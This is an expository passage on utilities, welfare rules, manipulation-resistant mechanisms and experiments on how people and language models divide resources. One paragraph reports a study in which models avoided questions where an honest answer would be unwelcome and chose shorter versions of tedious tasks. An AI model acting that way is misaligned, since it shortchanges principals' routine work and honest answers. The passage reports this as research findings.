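so the odds of choosing X depend only on the difference between the two utilities. If a principal chooses X over Y three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the principal also chooses Y over Z two times out of three, that difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the differences gives 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, so the principal should choose X over Z about 86% of the time. If the actual figure is very different, these utilities don't describe the principal well.

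Researchers sometimes express differences in utility in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of choosing the option with higher utility by ten, so a difference of 600 points means odds of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance.

The model measures how reliably someone chooses, which isn't always how much they care. Almost everyone would always choose €11 over €10 and €1,000 over €10, but the second difference matters far more. If the principal always makes the same choice, the best-fitting utility difference is infinite, and analysts have to add an assumption to keep it finite. A principal who answers carelessly will also seem to have weaker preferences than one who concentrates. Costs inferred from behaviour have the same weakness. Yamin and colleagues could estimate only the ratios between costs, because high costs with erratic decisions look the same as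 low costs with steady ones. Adding up utilities from either method therefore gives more influence to principals who choose more consistently.

### Utilities for bundles of goods

An agent that trades several goods needs a utility for every bundle it might hold. Each good can be in or out of a bundle, so n goods make 2ⁿ bundles. Ten goods make 1,024 bundles, and 20 make more than a million. No user will value a million bundles one by one, so designers use compact representations, which let the agent calculate each bundle's utility from a shorter list of numbers.

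The shortest common form gives each good a value and adds up the values, which takes 20 numbers for 20 goods. It can't describe goods that are worth more together than separately. In an earlier example, an agent valued two resources at 2 and 3 separately and at 7 together, which is 2 + 3 plus a bonus of 2 for having both. Allowing a bonus or penalty for every pair takes 20 + 190 = 210 numbers. This still can't describe three machine parts that are worth 10 together and nothing otherwise, since every single value and every pair bonus would have to be 0. Adding bonuses for groups of three raises the count to 1,350.

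Alternatively, the principal can list the bundles they want and give each a value. Any other bundle is then worth as much as the best listed bundle it contains. The three machine parts need only one entry. But if there are 20 equally useful items and the principal wants as many as possible, they would have to list every bundle except the empty one, while adding up the values of individual items would take only 20 numbers.

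The structure of a problem can reduce the number of utilities an agent needs. Chevaleyre and colleagues suggest dividing the water in a river into 100 resources, each worth 1% of the flow, so that farmers' agents can trade it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible bundles, but the resources are interchangeable, so a farmer's agent needs only 101 utilities, one for each amount from 0 to 100.

No way of writing down utility functions is short for all of them, so designers have to guess what kinds of preferences the principals will have. If an agent can only add up the values of separate items, it might buy one of three machine parts that are needed together without being able to afford the other two.

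### The agent's scale and the principal's

An agent can make every choice as its principal would and still measure utility on a different scale. The difference matters only when several agents negotiate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies a model in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. An agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks all lotteries over outcomes as its principal does. Its utility function must then be a positive multiple of the principal's, plus a constant.

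Suppose two perfectly aligned agents choose between two plans. Agent 1 uses its principal's utilities, and Agent 2 uses its principal's utilities multiplied by three.

| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principals' total | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Plan Y | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The agents maximise their own total and choose Plan Y, although Plan X has the higher total for the principals. Neither principal could find the problem by testing their own agent, because each agent ranks the plans correctly.

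Sourbut and colleagues prove that when perfectly aligned agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, the outcome is always Pareto optimal for their principals. The outcome is guaranteed to maximise the sum of the principals' utilities only if the scale of every agent's utility function is the same multiple of its principal's. Otherwise, the agents maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with weights that nobody may have chosen. To correct the scales, a designer has to know how the principals' utilities compare.

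In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. The utilities of both cars and the second passenger cover a range of 6, but the first passenger's cover only 2. The ratio of the passenger's scale to the car's is therefore 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. (The paper's appendix gives these the other way round, which contradicts its own definition.) Adding up the cars' utilities gives the first passenger's preferences three times the weight they should have.

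These cars aren't perfectly aligned either. Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by converting both utility functions to a standard scale and comparing them, with a score of 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The second car scores 5/6, but the first scores only 1/3 because it prefers having the motorway to itself, while its passenger would rather take the beach road. Correcting the scales wouldn't help this passenger much, since the car is pursuing the wrong outcome.

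### Do language models have coherent utilities?

When an agent is a language model, training may have given it preferences that neither its principal nor its developer chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had the models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then fitted a utility function to the choices, using a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed noise.

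The more capable models were more coherent. If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but they did so in fewer than 1% of sets for the largest models. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

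Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how utility rose with the number of lives saved in each country, then compared the curves. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, saving one life in Japan appeared to have the same utility as saving about ten in the United States.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale without a neutral answer and once on a five-point scale with a neutral answer. It again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose the neutral answer in every comparison on the five-point scale.

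This is a serious objection to saying that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were random, since random choices would have given all the countries roughly equal scores. The neutral answer could also be a learned response to sensitive questions, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. A designer mainly needs to know whether the agent will have a neutral option in the decisions it faces, because some agents won't, such as a program that has to send the only ambulance somewhere.

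Later experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made the choices more realistic by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Nearly all the models preferred questions on topics like those they chose when free to write about anything, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. An agent with these tendencies might neglect the routine work that its principal most wants done.

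More capable models again had fewer cycles when they chose between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this came from weaker models that often chose an option because of its position. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, excluding the most biased models left no clear relationship between capability and cycles.

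A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and normally picks tokens with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains that when the model answers with a single token, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the formula automatically fits any one choice between two options. The scores are useful as utilities only if they stay the same when the options change places or a new option appears. The models in this study mostly had transitive preferences, but their choices were sensitive to both changes.

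Even stable choices may be a poor guide to other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model won, its sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

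The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is close to chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. The promised outcome did have some effect, because the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. But a designer can't assume that a utility function fitted to a model's choices will predict how hard the model works.

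### People without a complete utility function

All the methods for finding a principal's utilities assume that the principal has utilities. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton dispute this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people care about several values that may have no common measure, and that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind a preference. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

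A simple test shows what it means for values to lack a common measure. Suppose an owner can't decide whether her agent should buy a piano or book a family holiday. If the two had equal utility, a €50 discount on the holiday would make her choose it. If she is still undecided after the discount, she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, so no pair of utilities can describe her preferences.

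Preferences may also depend on how someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. Developers use similar ratings to train language models, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings differed within three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. The paper concludes that people were forming their judgements on the spot rather than reporting settled views. Three pairs are limited evidence, and a phrase such as "ignoring alarms" may suggest worse intentions than a technical description does. But if the paper is right, asking more questions won't reveal a fixed utility function, because people form their preferences partly in response to the questions.

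The usual reply is that a rough function can be good enough for a narrow task. Suppose an owner sends an agent to buy faster computing and can say only that saving an hour is worth between €10 and €30 to her. The agent can pay €15 to save two hours, which are worth at least €20, and refuse to pay €70, because they are worth at most €60. If the price is €40, it should ask her. The agent is using a range of utility functions and acting only when they all lead to the same decision.

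This works because only time and money are at stake, and a mistake costs a few euros. If the agent were advising her on whether to move a parent into a care home, it would have to consider safety, independence, family duties and cost. The range of reasonable trade-offs could be so wide that it would have to ask her about almost every option.

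## Whether self-interested agents will carry out a welfare rule

An agent that knows its principal's utilities exactly may still have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the cluster groups adopt the utilitarian rule, and each agent sends its utilities to a program that adds them up. If all three report honestly, the program selects Plan 2 and C gets 2. If C's agent reports ten times its true utilities, the program selects Plan 5, as it did when C's developers changed their unit, and C gets 5. B's agent can do the same, which moves the choice to Plan 3, B's favourite. Once A's agent also exaggerates, the program selects Plan 2 again, but the reports are now a poor guide to who would gain most, and each agent has a reason to exaggerate further.

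Other rules invite different lies. In each row of the table, one agent misreports and the other two are honest.

| Rule | Honest choice | False report | New choice | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Plan 2 | C multiplies its utilities by 10 | Plan 5 | Rises from 2 to 5 |
| Leximin | Plan 5 | A divides its utilities by 10 | Plan 2 | Rises from 5 to 20 |
| Product | Plan 3 | C reports 2 instead of 4 for Plan 3 | Plan 5 | Rises from 4 to 5 |
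| Borda count | Plan 3 | C ranks Plan 3 last | Plan 5 | Rises from 4 to 5 |

The product rule ignores exaggeration across the board, but C can still play down the one plan it wants to defeat. (An agent could also change what other people want, which a later section covers.)

### What ranking rules can't prevent

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable ranking rule is safe from such lies. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem for rules that always pick exactly one winner from three or more outcomes, when agents may have any ranking. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

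- One fixed agent's favourite always wins.
- Some outcome never wins, whatever the agents report.
- In some situation, an agent can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) resembles the proof of Arrow's theorem. It uses coalitions that can stop one outcome from winning if all their members rank another above it. If no agent can ever gain by lying about its ranking and every outcome can win, some single agent can do this alone for every pair of outcomes, which makes that agent a dictator.

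We can escape the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. The groups' preferences over the four efficient cluster plans have the shape that rules out majority cycles, so each group can name its favourite and they can adopt the middle one along the line, which is Plan 3. C would prefer Plan 5, but C can move the middle only by naming a plan on the far side of Plan 3, which makes the result worse for C. This works only if preferences really have that shape. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting rankings that don't fit just forces agents to lie.

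The groups could also pick one group at random and adopt its favourite plan. No group gains by lying, and with three or more outcomes this is the only truthful random rule that always ends in a Pareto optimal outcome. But another lottery can give every group a higher expected utility. Here A, B and C would expect about 12.3, 3.7 and 3 from the random pick, but 12.5, 5 and 3.5 from a lottery with a one-quarter chance of Plan 2 and a three-quarters chance of Plan 3.

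Bartholdi and colleagues suggested in 1989 that a rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful lie takes too much computation. The Borda count fails this test because an agent that knows the other votes can put the plan it wants first, then fill each lower place with any plan that can go there without overtaking it. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the plan with the fewest first places, finding such a lie is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. This protects elections with many plans, but five plans have only 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all.

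Conitzer and Walsh mention two problems with lying by voters. Everyone wastes effort working out good lies, and less well-informed voters are at a disadvantage. Software agents make the second problem worse, since an owner with a weaker agent would lose influence over the group's choice as well as money in trades.

### A tax on changing the outcome

If agents can pay, the group can charge them so that each does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed doing this with a tax that Edward Clarke devised in 1971. They saw negotiation mainly as a way of finding out what agents want, so a method that gets agents to answer honestly would leave less to negotiate.

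In a simpler scheme, each agent would bid an amount for each plan, and the system would choose the plan with the highest total and collect the bids. Agents would bid too little, hoping the others' bids would be enough. Under the Clarke tax, an agent pays only if its report changes the outcome, and it pays the amount the others lose from the change.

We assume one unit of utility is worth one credit to every group. We find the taxes by adding up the reports with each agent left out in turn.

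| Reports included | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Tax on the agent left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 15 | |
| Without A | 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Without B | 22 | 22 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 22 − 22 = 0 |
| Without C | 22 | 22 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 22 − 22 = 0 |

Plan 2 wins. Without A, B and C could have had a total of 10, but under Plan 2 they get 4, so A pays the difference of 6 credits. B and C pay nothing.

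C's agent could still bring about any other plan by reporting a large enough utility for it. The next table shows C's result in each case.

| Plan | Worth to C | Tax on C | Net result for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Plan 4 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Plan 5 | 5 | 12 | −7 |

The tenfold exaggeration that paid off under the plain sum would now cost C 12 credits for a plan worth 5.

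In general, an agent does best by reporting its true utilities, whatever the others report. Its net result is its own utility from the chosen plan, plus the others' reported total for that plan, minus the highest total the others could have had without the agent. The agent can't affect the last amount, so it does best under the plan that maximizes the sum of the first two. The program selects that plan if the agent reports its true utilities.

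But the groups end up with (14, 2, 2) after tax, which is very unequal. If the tax leaves the group, the total of 18 is lower than the 20 they would have had under Plan 3 with no tax. Like side payments, the method also favours richer owners.

### Where the tax can go

Returning the money to the group would undo the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose B and C each received half of A's tax, or 3 credits. If C's agent reported that Plan 5 was worth 13 credits instead of 5, Plan 2 would still win, but A's tax would rise from 6 to 14 and C's half from 3 to 7.

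Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore divide the society into separate voting groups, and each taxed agent pays an agent in another group. The cluster groups' 6 credits might go to the users of a different machine. Agents without a common currency could record a debt and work it off later by helping with another agent's goals. Ephrati and Rosenschein leave open how to enforce these debts, since an agent might keep joining new voting groups to avoid them. The waste usually shrinks as a group grows, because a single agent is then less likely to change the outcome.

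The tax also offers no protection against agents that lie together. If B and C each report that Plan 5 is worth 30 to them, it wins with a total of 65. It would still have won if either one of those reports were removed, so neither agent pays anything. Both get 5 instead of 2, while the sum of true utilities falls from 24 to 15. An owner who can register two agents under different names can do this alone.

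A similar difficulty arises when a plan requires work from the agents. The designer has to fix each agent's share in advance, because agents that expect to do more of the work on plans they say they like will understate how much they like them. Ephrati and Rosenschein thought it fairer to give more work to agents whose declared goals a plan satisfies, but an agent could then declare a false goal and hope that the group still chose something it wanted. Their follow-up, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, adds that agents cannot keep their preferences private and need a central agent to count the votes.

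### A buyer and a seller

In the cluster example the Clarke tax brings in money, but when two agents trade, the same method needs a subsidy. Suppose a seller values a resource at 4 and a buyer values it at 7. For both to report honestly, the buyer should pay 4, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller should receive 7, which is what the buyer gains. Neither agent's own report affects the amount it pays or receives. A third party has to supply the 3-credit difference.

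*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) showed that no other scheme avoids the problem in general. It considered one buyer and one seller, neither of whom knows the other's value for the object. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can meet four conditions at once: honesty is each side's best policy on average, the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to pay.

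The result covers informal bargaining as well as formal mechanisms. By the revelation principle, any procedure in which agents settle into stable strategies has a counterpart with the same outcomes, in which agents report their values and have no reason to lie. The original procedure can't meet the four conditions if its counterpart can't. So when self-interested agents with private utilities bargain over side payments, they will sometimes miss a deal that would raise the sum of their utilities. Endriss and colleagues avoid this issue by taking each agent's test for acceptable deals as given and leaving the incentives for particular negotiation strategies to other research.

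The loss can be fairly small. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best feasible procedure trades only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It misses many small gains but captures about 84% of the total possible gain.

*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains from trade, and no higher guarantee holds in every case. Researchers previously knew only that the guarantee was between 0.317 and 0.736. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports a guarantee of about 0.888 for total welfare, which also counts the object's value to a seller who keeps it. For example, if a seller who values the object at 4 fails to trade with a buyer who values it at 7, the whole gain of 3 is lost, but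 total welfare is still 4 out of a possible 7.

A fixed price may be enough to capture much of the gains from trade between a buyer and a seller. If the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's, any fixed price between the two medians captures at least half of the possible gains. The agents only accept or refuse the price, so they gain nothing by lying, and the buyer's payment goes straight to the seller.

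### Agents that follow different welfare functions

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they know each other's utilities and each wants a fair outcome. In the cluster example, all three rules are respectable, but group A does best under the utilitarian rule, B under the product rule and C under leximin. If three developers each build a different one of these rules into their agents, the agents will pursue different plans.

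In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when agents follow different welfare rules. Their agents learned to play simple games, and the work predates the widespread use of language-model agents. In one game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, their payoffs are (4, 1), and if both choose Stravinsky, they are (2, 2). If they choose differently, both get 0. Bach gives the larger total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. A shared coin toss between the two gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which have the largest product. If one agent plays Bach to maximise the sum and the other plays Stravinsky to protect the worse-off player, both get 0.

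Welfare functions still exclude some demands. Given a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player might prefer (1, 11), but no impartial rule would support it, because swapping the players turns it into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). In a symmetric game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule recommends a fair coin toss. Reasonable rules therefore disagree in asymmetric games, where the players can't swap places.

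Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric games, pairs that followed the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different ones did much worse.

One of these games takes place on a grid with coins. The players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Each player can also collect other coins alone. Their total payoff is largest if they always collect the cooperation coin, but a rule that penalizes inequality sometimes lets the player who gains less collect a coin alone. Some agents mistook this for cheating and punished it.

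The experiment scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under one of the two rules. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximised the sum, but only 0.12 when the second player's agent instead maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept both rules. Such an agent checks whether the other player is just following a different rule. If so, it picks a rule again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits neither rule. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player was one of these agents, and to 0.91 when the first player was.

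Flexible agents, however, are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either rule follows the other player's rule whenever that player accepts only one. An owner who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to send a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents with different rules do badly. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, if neither agent's strategy can be exploited, each gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two rules, which is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. Compared with either agreement, at least one player is worse off and neither is better off.

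These were two-player games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs and couldn't talk. The language-model agents in Liang and Xu's experiment could exchange offers and nearly always reached agreement. That suggests outright failure is less likely when agents can negotiate, but those agents weren't committed to conflicting principles.

Agents that share a welfare rule may still break it. In the earlier example, leximin required Mary to make a swap with Bob that lowered her utility by 2 units. If they meet only once, a selfish Mary will refuse. If they meet repeatedly, Bob can stop cooperating after a refusal. Suppose his cooperation adds g to Mary's utility in every later round, and she values each round at 0.96 of the one before, as most of the agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments did. Cooperation in the later rounds is then worth 24g to her today, so making the swap is in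 her interest if g is more than 1/12. An agent that rarely deals with the same partners has much less to lose by breaking the rule.

### Finding the best allocation

Even honest agents that agree on a rule may be unable to work out what it recommends when there are many options. A program can check every option if there are only five plans, but 20 items can be divided among three agents in about 3.5 billion ways.

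The sum of utilities is easy to maximise if each agent adds up the values of separate items, because each item can go to whoever values it most. It becomes hard when agents want combinations. Suppose every agent wants one particular bundle, which is worth 1 if complete and nothing otherwise. The largest sum is then the largest number of bundles that don't overlap, and finding that number is NP-hard. Maximising the sum for arbitrary utility functions is therefore NP-hard too.

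The lowest utility and the product of utilities are hard to maximise even when each agent's utility is the sum of the values of its items. Suppose two agents both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Every complete division gives a total utility of 30. The lowest utility can reach 15, and the product 225, only if the items split into two sets of equal value, as they do here (8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4). A program that always found the best division could therefore be used to check whether any given list of numbers splits into two sets with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

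Aiming only for Pareto efficiency doesn't remove the difficulty, since even checking whether a given allocation is efficient is typically hard, according to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*. Leaving the agents to trade doesn't remove it either, because they may need a very long series of deals.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases can still be solved, as Spliddit's program for maximising the product of utilities showed. The lecture notes describe a standard method for maximising the lowest utility. Each agent lists the bundles it wants and their values. The method then finds the largest number y such that every agent's utility is at least y, no item goes to two agents and no agent receives more than one of its listed bundles. General-purpose optimisation software can solve problems in this form.

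For larger problems, a designer can use a fast method that guarantees some fraction of the best result:

- **Sum.** If each agent wants a single bundle of at most k items, the program can keep granting the most valuable bundle that is still available. Each bundle it grants blocks at most k others that the best allocation would have included, none of them worth more. The result is therefore at least 1/k of the largest sum.
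- **Product.** When values add up, a method that Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish published in 2018 guarantees about 69% of the highest possible geometric mean.
- **Lowest utility.** Bezáková and Dani showed in 2005 that, even when values add up, no fast method can guarantee more than half of the best minimum unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution.

Approximation can also make lying profitable again under the Clarke tax, because the argument for honesty depends on the program finding the plan with the largest reported sum. Suppose that, to save time, the program considers only each group's favourite plan. With honest reports, it compares Plans 1, 3 and 5 and selects Plan 1, so C gets 0. If C's agent claims that Plan 2 is C's favourite and worth 6, the program selects Plan 2. The other groups' total under Plan 2 is 22, the most they could have had without C, so C pays no tax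 and gains 2 by lying.

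## Which divisions people and language models choose

The arguments so far leave several defensible rules, and each cluster group does best under a different one. Evidence about which divisions people choose could help the groups decide, especially if those people chose before knowing which share would be theirs. A designer who plans to let a language model divide things up also needs to know which divisions the model would choose.

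### Groups that agree on an income rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested what Rawls and Harsanyi had predicted people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. They put students at three North American universities and in Warsaw into groups of five, and asked most of the groups to agree on a principle for distributing income. In most versions, each student would then draw an income class at random and receive real money according to it. The groups could propose principles of their own, but the instructions described four:

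- maximise the lowest income, as Rawls argued;
- maximise the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view;
- maximise the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum (a floor);
- maximise the average, but limit the gap between the richest and the poorest.

A group that chose a floor or a limit also had to name the amount.

The table shows a sample problem from the instructions. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models. It reports the share of people in each class, so we can work out the averages.

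| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

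Maximising the average selects Distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects Distribution 4. A floor of $13,000 or $14,000 selects Distribution 3.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 63 (78%) chose an income floor, ten maximised the average and only one maximised the lowest income. In the discussions, many students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but people who worked hard should be able to earn more.

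However, the groups set very different floors, and the distribution they choose depends on the floor's level. The mean floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American university and almost $20,000 in Warsaw. A floor of $11,000 excludes nothing in the table, so it leads to Distribution 1, just like maximising the average. A floor of $15,000 leads to Distribution 4, Rawls's choice. The cluster groups would have the same problem if they maximised the sum of utilities subject to a floor, since a floor of 2 selects Plan 2, a floor of 4 selects Plan 3 and a floor of 5 selects Plan 5.

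The result doesn't refute Harsanyi either, because his argument concerns average utility, not average income. If an extra dollar adds less utility for a richer person, maximising average utility gives the poor some protection. For example, if a person's utility is −1 divided by their income, Distribution 3 has the highest expected utility. A cautious person with no interest in fairness could therefore make the same choice as a group that wants a floor of $14,000. The evidence against Rawls is clearer, since later experiments using majority votes or individual choices also found little support for maximising the lowest income.

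### Other menus and other settings

In experiments that Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reported in 2004, participants chose between ways of dividing money among three people. A mixture of efficiency, concern for the worst-off (maximin) and self-interest explained most of the choices, and explained them better than theories in which people simply dislike inequality. Someone who dislikes inequality may approve of narrowing a gap by taking money from the richest person even when this doesn't help the poorest, but maximin gives no reason to approve.

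Concern for the worst-off was stronger in a 2023 study by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group with unequal starting positions. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. Participants couldn't choose to maximise the total above a floor, so anyone who would have preferred that compromise had to choose something else. This may explain part of the contrast with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups.

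People's own circumstances also affect what they think is fair. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) had participants in Oxford and Cape Town divide money among four people who had either earned their starting amounts or received them at random. In both cities, relatively well-off participants left more of the inequality among the others in place when the others had earned their starting amounts. Relatively poor participants made no such distinction. Michelbach (2003), in *Doing Rawls Justice*, argues that judgements about fair distribution combine several principles. If so, each rule from the earlier sections can describe at most part of what people choose.

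### Language models behind the veil

Deck and colleagues gave Frohlich and Oppenheimer's task to groups of language-model agents, which took turns to speak and had to reach a unanimous decision. Of 33 groups, 29 chose a floor, one chose to maximise the average and three failed to agree. Of the 34 human groups they used for comparison, 23 chose a floor and seven failed to agree.

They conclude that the agents agreed more readily than people do, but the comparison is probably unfair to the people. The human counts match Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups that played for regular stakes, so the seven groups that failed to agree appear to be the Polish ones, which had to vote after only five minutes. In North America, where students could keep talking, every group that needed unanimity reached it. Excluding the failures, 85% of the human groups and 97% of the agent groups chose a floor, a much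 smaller difference.

The agents' choices also depended on how Deck and colleagues set them up. With models from Chinese developers, 14 of 33 groups maximised the lowest income and 15 chose a floor. With models from US developers, 4 groups maximised the lowest income and 21 chose a floor. When the agents' personas were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English. An owner who chooses a model and a language may therefore be choosing a distributive rule without realising it. It's also unclear how much the veil affects an agent that receives only symbolic payments. The models' training data may also include accounts of the original experiment.

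*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models more directly. It gave seven models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6-Terra, questions that 150 people had already answered. In each question, four pirates share ten items, and one of them has to judge their own share. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and their own share at $73. The share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total ($59).

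The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra did so 61% of the time, less often than the smallest model in the main comparison. The models were more likely than people to call envy-free divisions fair, but the models' approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. People sometimes accepted a swap that left them worse off and helped another pirate, but the models almost never did.

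The wording of the question also affected the models' reasoning. When three of the models could see everyone's bundle and had the option to swap, they tended to reason about their own gain. When they were asked instead whether their share was acceptable, they tended to check whether it was proportional or envy-free. The models were judging their own shares, so we can't infer from these results how they would divide things among other people.

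### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) describes a benchmark in which language models divide work among others. A model assigns questions in mathematics and general knowledge to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 questions. Shi and colleagues grouped the questions so that the same recipients tend to do well throughout a sequence, which forces the model to choose between using the best recipients and sharing out the work.

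They treat each assignment as a job opportunity, so a recipient's welfare is the number of assignments it gets. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of these numbers. The coefficient is 0 if everyone gets the same number and close to 1 if one recipient gets everything. Efficiency is the return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by a cost based on the length of the answers. The score for each sequence is

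score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The table compares four of the 20 models with three simple strategies. It gives averages over the sequences, so the scores don't exactly equal fairness times efficiency.

| | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest score of any model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest efficiency of any model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
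| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest assignments | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose from the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because the models accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity, but low scores may show that the models allocated badly, whatever they were aiming for. An allocator that aimed only for productivity should achieve it, yet the most efficient model reached only 57% of the last strategy's efficiency. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and giving each question to whoever had received the fewest scored higher than all of them. Grok-4 was both less fair and less efficient than this strategy,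 so no weighting of fairness and efficiency would justify its choices.

Two other details support this explanation. The models with the best chat ratings relied more on recipients' initial ratings than on their later performance. Shi and colleagues also kept only the last three turns in a model's context, which may have made it hard to notice which recipients were doing well. The efficient strategy, by contrast, used each recipient's returns to date.

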